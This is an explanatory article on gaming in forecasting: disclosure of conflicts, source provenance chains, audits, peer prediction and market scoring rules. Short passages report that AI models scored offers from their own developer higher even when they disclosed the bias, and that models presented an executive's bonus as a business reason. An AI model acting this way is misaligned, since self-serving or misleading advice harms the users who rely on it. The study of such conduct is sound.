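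Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or because they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues report mixed evidence for the first reason. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down to keep it believable. The evidence for the second reason was stronger, because people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

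Probabilities leave less room for exaggeration than dollar amounts. Suppose the manager thinks a rate cut has a 60% chance, the colleague with the bonds says 80%, and the manager gives this advice a weight of 0.5. The manager then moves to 70%. If disclosure lowers the weight to 0.25, the colleague must say 100% to move the manager to 70%, and will have a Brier score of 1 if the bank doesn't cut.

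### When disclosing an interest backfires

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers were rewarded only if the person chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their reward, 52% of people followed the advice. When they disclosed the reward, 81% did, even though people trusted the advice less. People said they felt pressure to help the adviser and were uncomfortable turning the recommendation down.

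The pressure to follow advice depends on who discloses the adviser's reward. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that in one version, 84% of people followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the reward, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it. In another version, letting people change their choice after the adviser had left reduced the share who followed the advice from 88% to 50%. The manager would therefore do better to learn about the bonds from the firm's compliance department than from the colleague during a meeting, and to settle on a forecast after the colleague has left.

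People can also mistake an admission of bias for a sign of expertise. Sah describes an experiment in which about 450 men watched a video of an actor playing a surgeon and explaining two treatments for prostate cancer. Of the men who heard the surgeon admit a bias towards surgery, 74% chose it, compared with 65% of the others. The admission increased their trust in the surgeon's expertise. A forecaster who says "I work with this AI model every day, so I'm biased towards it" could have the same effect on readers.

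Even a careful disclosure may change nothing. In a study of about 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital, sent letters before appointments disclosing doctors' large financial ties to industry. Sah reports that 57% were aware of their doctor's conflict afterwards, but the letters didn't significantly affect trust or the number of missed appointments. Patients who are ill can't easily switch doctors. A manager with six forecasters has more choice, and Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they could compare it with unconflicted advice, but only if they received both at once, they knew which was which, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

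Some experiments found that disclosure made advice less biased, particularly when advisers could build a reputation or faced penalties. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lies too easy to detect. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value and often gave advice outside it, so the people they advised could tell they had lied. Real advisers can usually claim that they believed their own advice, and this is often true. Sah adds that disclosure improved advice where professional norms put the client first, and made it worse where they favoured profit.

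A forecasting record falls between these cases. Nobody can prove from the result of one meeting that a forecast of 85% was exaggerated. But if a colleague overestimates the chance of rate cuts only when they own bonds, a few years of results could reveal the pattern.

AI models can have conflicts of interest too, and admitting one doesn't remove it. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models scored job offers, some of which involved the model's developer. Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 mentioned one in 54.6% of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but it still scored those offers markedly higher than others. Admitting a bias seems to have caused it with the coin jars, but this test doesn't show that it did so here.

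A model may also mention an interest without treating it as a problem. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found that models could state that a decision would earn an executive a bonus, then offer the bonus as a business reason for the decision. A manager who only checked whether the model had mentioned the bonus would miss this.

### Records, graded chains and private proofs

No single check deals with every kind of gaming, and each leaves a determined forecaster some way round it.

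| Kind of gaming | A check that helps | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a common source | Logs from the firm's AI service | Ask the AI on a private phone |
| Presenting one source as several | Tracing each report to its origin | Create origins that nobody can link |
| Claiming a prestigious source | A digital signature from that source | Cite a genuine document that doesn't support the claim |
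| Selecting true facts | A record of everything the forecaster read | Do the first search off the record |
| Exaggerating after admitting an interest | Scores over many forecasts | Exaggerate only when the stake is large |

Authenticated records work best against false claims about prestige, because a forecaster can't forge the central bank's digital signature. But a signature doesn't establish that the sender is honest or independent of other sources, as He and Yu point out. Three newsletters could all sign their articles and still have copied the same forecast.

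Raja's method adds a grade for each person or program that handled a claim. It comes from the study of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Muslim scholars recorded the chain of people who passed on each report, graded every narrator for integrity and precision, and gave the chain the grade of its weakest member. Raja does the same for the documents, software and AI models that pass on a claim. In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system quarantined every claim whose chain included a rejected link.

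The grades were less reliable. Audits recovered the correct grade for three of four links but missed the fourth, which had the highest rate of faults, because it appeared too rarely in the sample. A dishonest forecaster could exploit this by using each identity only a few times. Raja also does not cover collusion, although the method raises a claim's grade when several independent chains support it, which gives people a reason to collude.

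Some forecasters have good reasons to keep their sources secret. Bara gives the example of a journalist who wants to show that two reports came from different people without identifying either, and suggests that cryptography might make this possible. Each forecaster would first publish a *commitment*, a string of characters computed from their list of sources and a secret random number. The string doesn't reveal the list, but the forecaster can't change the list later without detection. The forecasters would then use a cryptographic protocol to prove that their lists share no entries, or no more than an agreed number.

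The proof would cover only the sources on the lists, so a colleague could leave out the AI before making the commitment. The lists would therefore have to come from logs that the forecasters can't edit. Both the logs and the proof could still miss an unrecorded source shared by two different entries.

### How large an audit penalty must be

An auditor can catch some of what a log misses, for instance by asking a colleague to reproduce their analysis. Audits also deter lying if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. In the bonus example, hiding the AI earned each of the pair an extra $70. If the firm audits 5% of forecasts and an audit always detects a lie, the penalty must exceed $70 / 0.05, or $1,400. If audits detect only half the lies in the forecasts they check, the penalty must exceed $2,800, which is far more than the bonus itself.

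Firms may be reluctant to impose such penalties, especially since some omissions are honest mistakes. Losing access to future work could serve the same purpose for human forecasters, but it would do little to stop someone who can replace an AI agent with a new one under another name.

### Payments that mistake copying for knowledge

Many forecasts take years to resolve, and some questions never get a clear answer. *Peer prediction* pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports, so nobody has to know the outcome. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) propose paying for mutual information, which measures how much one person's report helps predict another's. Someone who distorts what they know can only lower this amount, so each person has a reason to be truthful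 if the others are.

The method fails when people can consult a common source. Suppose a rate cut has even odds, and two colleagues do separate research that is right 70% of the time. Their answers agree 58% of the time, which gives a mutual information of about 0.019 bits. If both instead copy an AI model that is also right 70% of the time, they always agree, so the mutual information is 1 bit and they earn about 54 times as much. They would earn the same amount if they both copied the result of a coin toss.

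*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a common alternative that rewards people for agreeing on the same question and penalises them for agreeing on different questions. Two people who always answer "yes" therefore gain nothing. If half of all outcomes are "yes", the two researchers agree 58% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, a difference of 8 percentage points. The difference is 50 points for the two who copy the AI. According to the paper, the usual theory of peer prediction assumes that people have no signals that take so little effort to get.

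*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that if people have access to several signals, a rule that uses only their reports can't guarantee that honest reporting always earns the most. When the good signal takes effort to obtain, everybody can sometimes earn more by reporting a poor one that takes less effort. The paper suggests comparing some reports, chosen at random, with others known to reflect the good signal. For example, the manager could pay a trusted analyst to study a few of the questions and reward colleagues for agreeing with that analyst.

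A manager who knows which AI the colleagues use can also ask it first and pay only for information beyond its answer. Colleagues would then earn nothing by copying that AI, but they might still earn something by copying a different one.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, introduced by Prelec in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If everyone gives the same answer and expects this, they all score zero, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains. But people can still raise their scores by copying if only part of the group does it. Suppose six colleagues each predict that half the group will say "yes", and four of them pass on an AI's "yes". Those four each score ln(0.667 / 0.5), or 0.29, for their answers, while the two who did their own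 research and said "no" each score −0.41.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses these payments to evaluate and train language models, rewarding an answer that helps a judge model predict other participants' answers. If the participants are copies of one model, they could be rewarded for a shared mistake that the judge doesn't already expect, because each copy's answer helps the judge predict the others.

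### Paying for improvements to the current forecast

If the outcome will become known, a *market scoring rule* can reduce the need for disclosure. The market displays a single forecast, which traders change in turn. Each trader earns the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A trader who repeats the current forecast therefore earns zero, as *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out.

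In the most common version, the payoff is

b × ln(p′ / p),

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the old and new forecasts gave to what happened, and b is a number that sets the size of the stakes. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains that each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the organiser pays only for the final forecast. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the organiser can lose at most b × ln 2, or about $69 if b is $100.

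Suppose the first trader's AI model says that there will be a rate cut, and it is right 70% of the time. The trader moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. A second trader has the same answer from the same AI but thinks it is new evidence, and so moves the forecast to 84.5%. The correct probability is still 70%, so with b = 1 the second trader's expected payoff is

0.7 × ln(0.845 / 0.70) + 0.3 × ln(0.155 / 0.30) = 0.132 − 0.198 = −0.066.

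| Trade | Correct probability after the trade | Expected payoff if b is $100 |
|---|---|---|
| First trader moves 50% to 70% | 70% | $8.20 |
| Second trader repeats 70% | 70% | $0 |
| Second trader copies and moves 70% to 84.5% | 70% | −$6.60 |
| Second trader has independent evidence and moves 70% to 84.5% | 84.5% | $5.70 |

The market pays the second trader for new evidence and charges them for double counting, without anyone having to disclose a source. Traders also have a reason to check whether the current forecast already includes what they know. A trader who notices a copier's mistake can expect to earn $6.60 by moving the forecast back to 70%.

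A trader also gains nothing by presenting one source as several. Moving the forecast from 50% to 60% under one name and from 60% to 70% under another earns the same total as moving it from 50% to 70% at once, because the score for 60% cancels out. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) describes a modified rule for traders with limited budgets that also prevents them from profiting by splitting a trade between identities.

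Copiers may take a long time to notice that they are losing money. The second trader in the example profits whenever the bank cuts, which is 70% of the time. The results vary so much that the average loss would reach twice its standard error only after about 140 such bets. Meanwhile, the displayed forecast would often be too high. The rule also rewards whoever uses the AI first, even if they did no research.

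Some traders may accept the loss. The colleague with the bonds could pay an expected $6.60 to raise the forecast to 84.5%, which is cheap if other people will buy bonds as a result. A larger b makes this more expensive, but it also increases the organiser's maximum loss.

Traders who can trade more than once may also delay revealing what they know, or disguise it. Company insiders, for example, disguise what they know by adding random orders to the trades they must report. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) cites a result that honest reporting is an equilibrium for such traders if their private information is independent once the outcome is known. People who asked the same AI don't meet this condition. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) notes that traders may hide information, although earlier work on a restricted setting found that they don't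 mislead each other in equilibrium.

A market also can't correct a mistake that all its traders share. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents traded on 50 questions under a market scoring rule. On any given question, the agents tended to be either all correct or all wrong. If they had made errors independently at the same average rate, this would have happened on fewer than one question in 200. However, the agents bet whenever their confidence exceeded the price, and a formula fixed the size of each bet. An agent therefore had little opportunity to hold back when the price already included its evidence, so the experiment was a weak test of the incentive the scoring rule is meant to create.

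*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that would reward disclosure as well as accuracy. Traders would submit evidence with their forecasts, and the payment formula would change when a trader's evidence improved the quality of what the market had collected. Later traders could then see what the current forecast already takes into account. But whoever judges the evidence would have to recognise reworded copies, or traders could be rewarded for submitting the same source twice.
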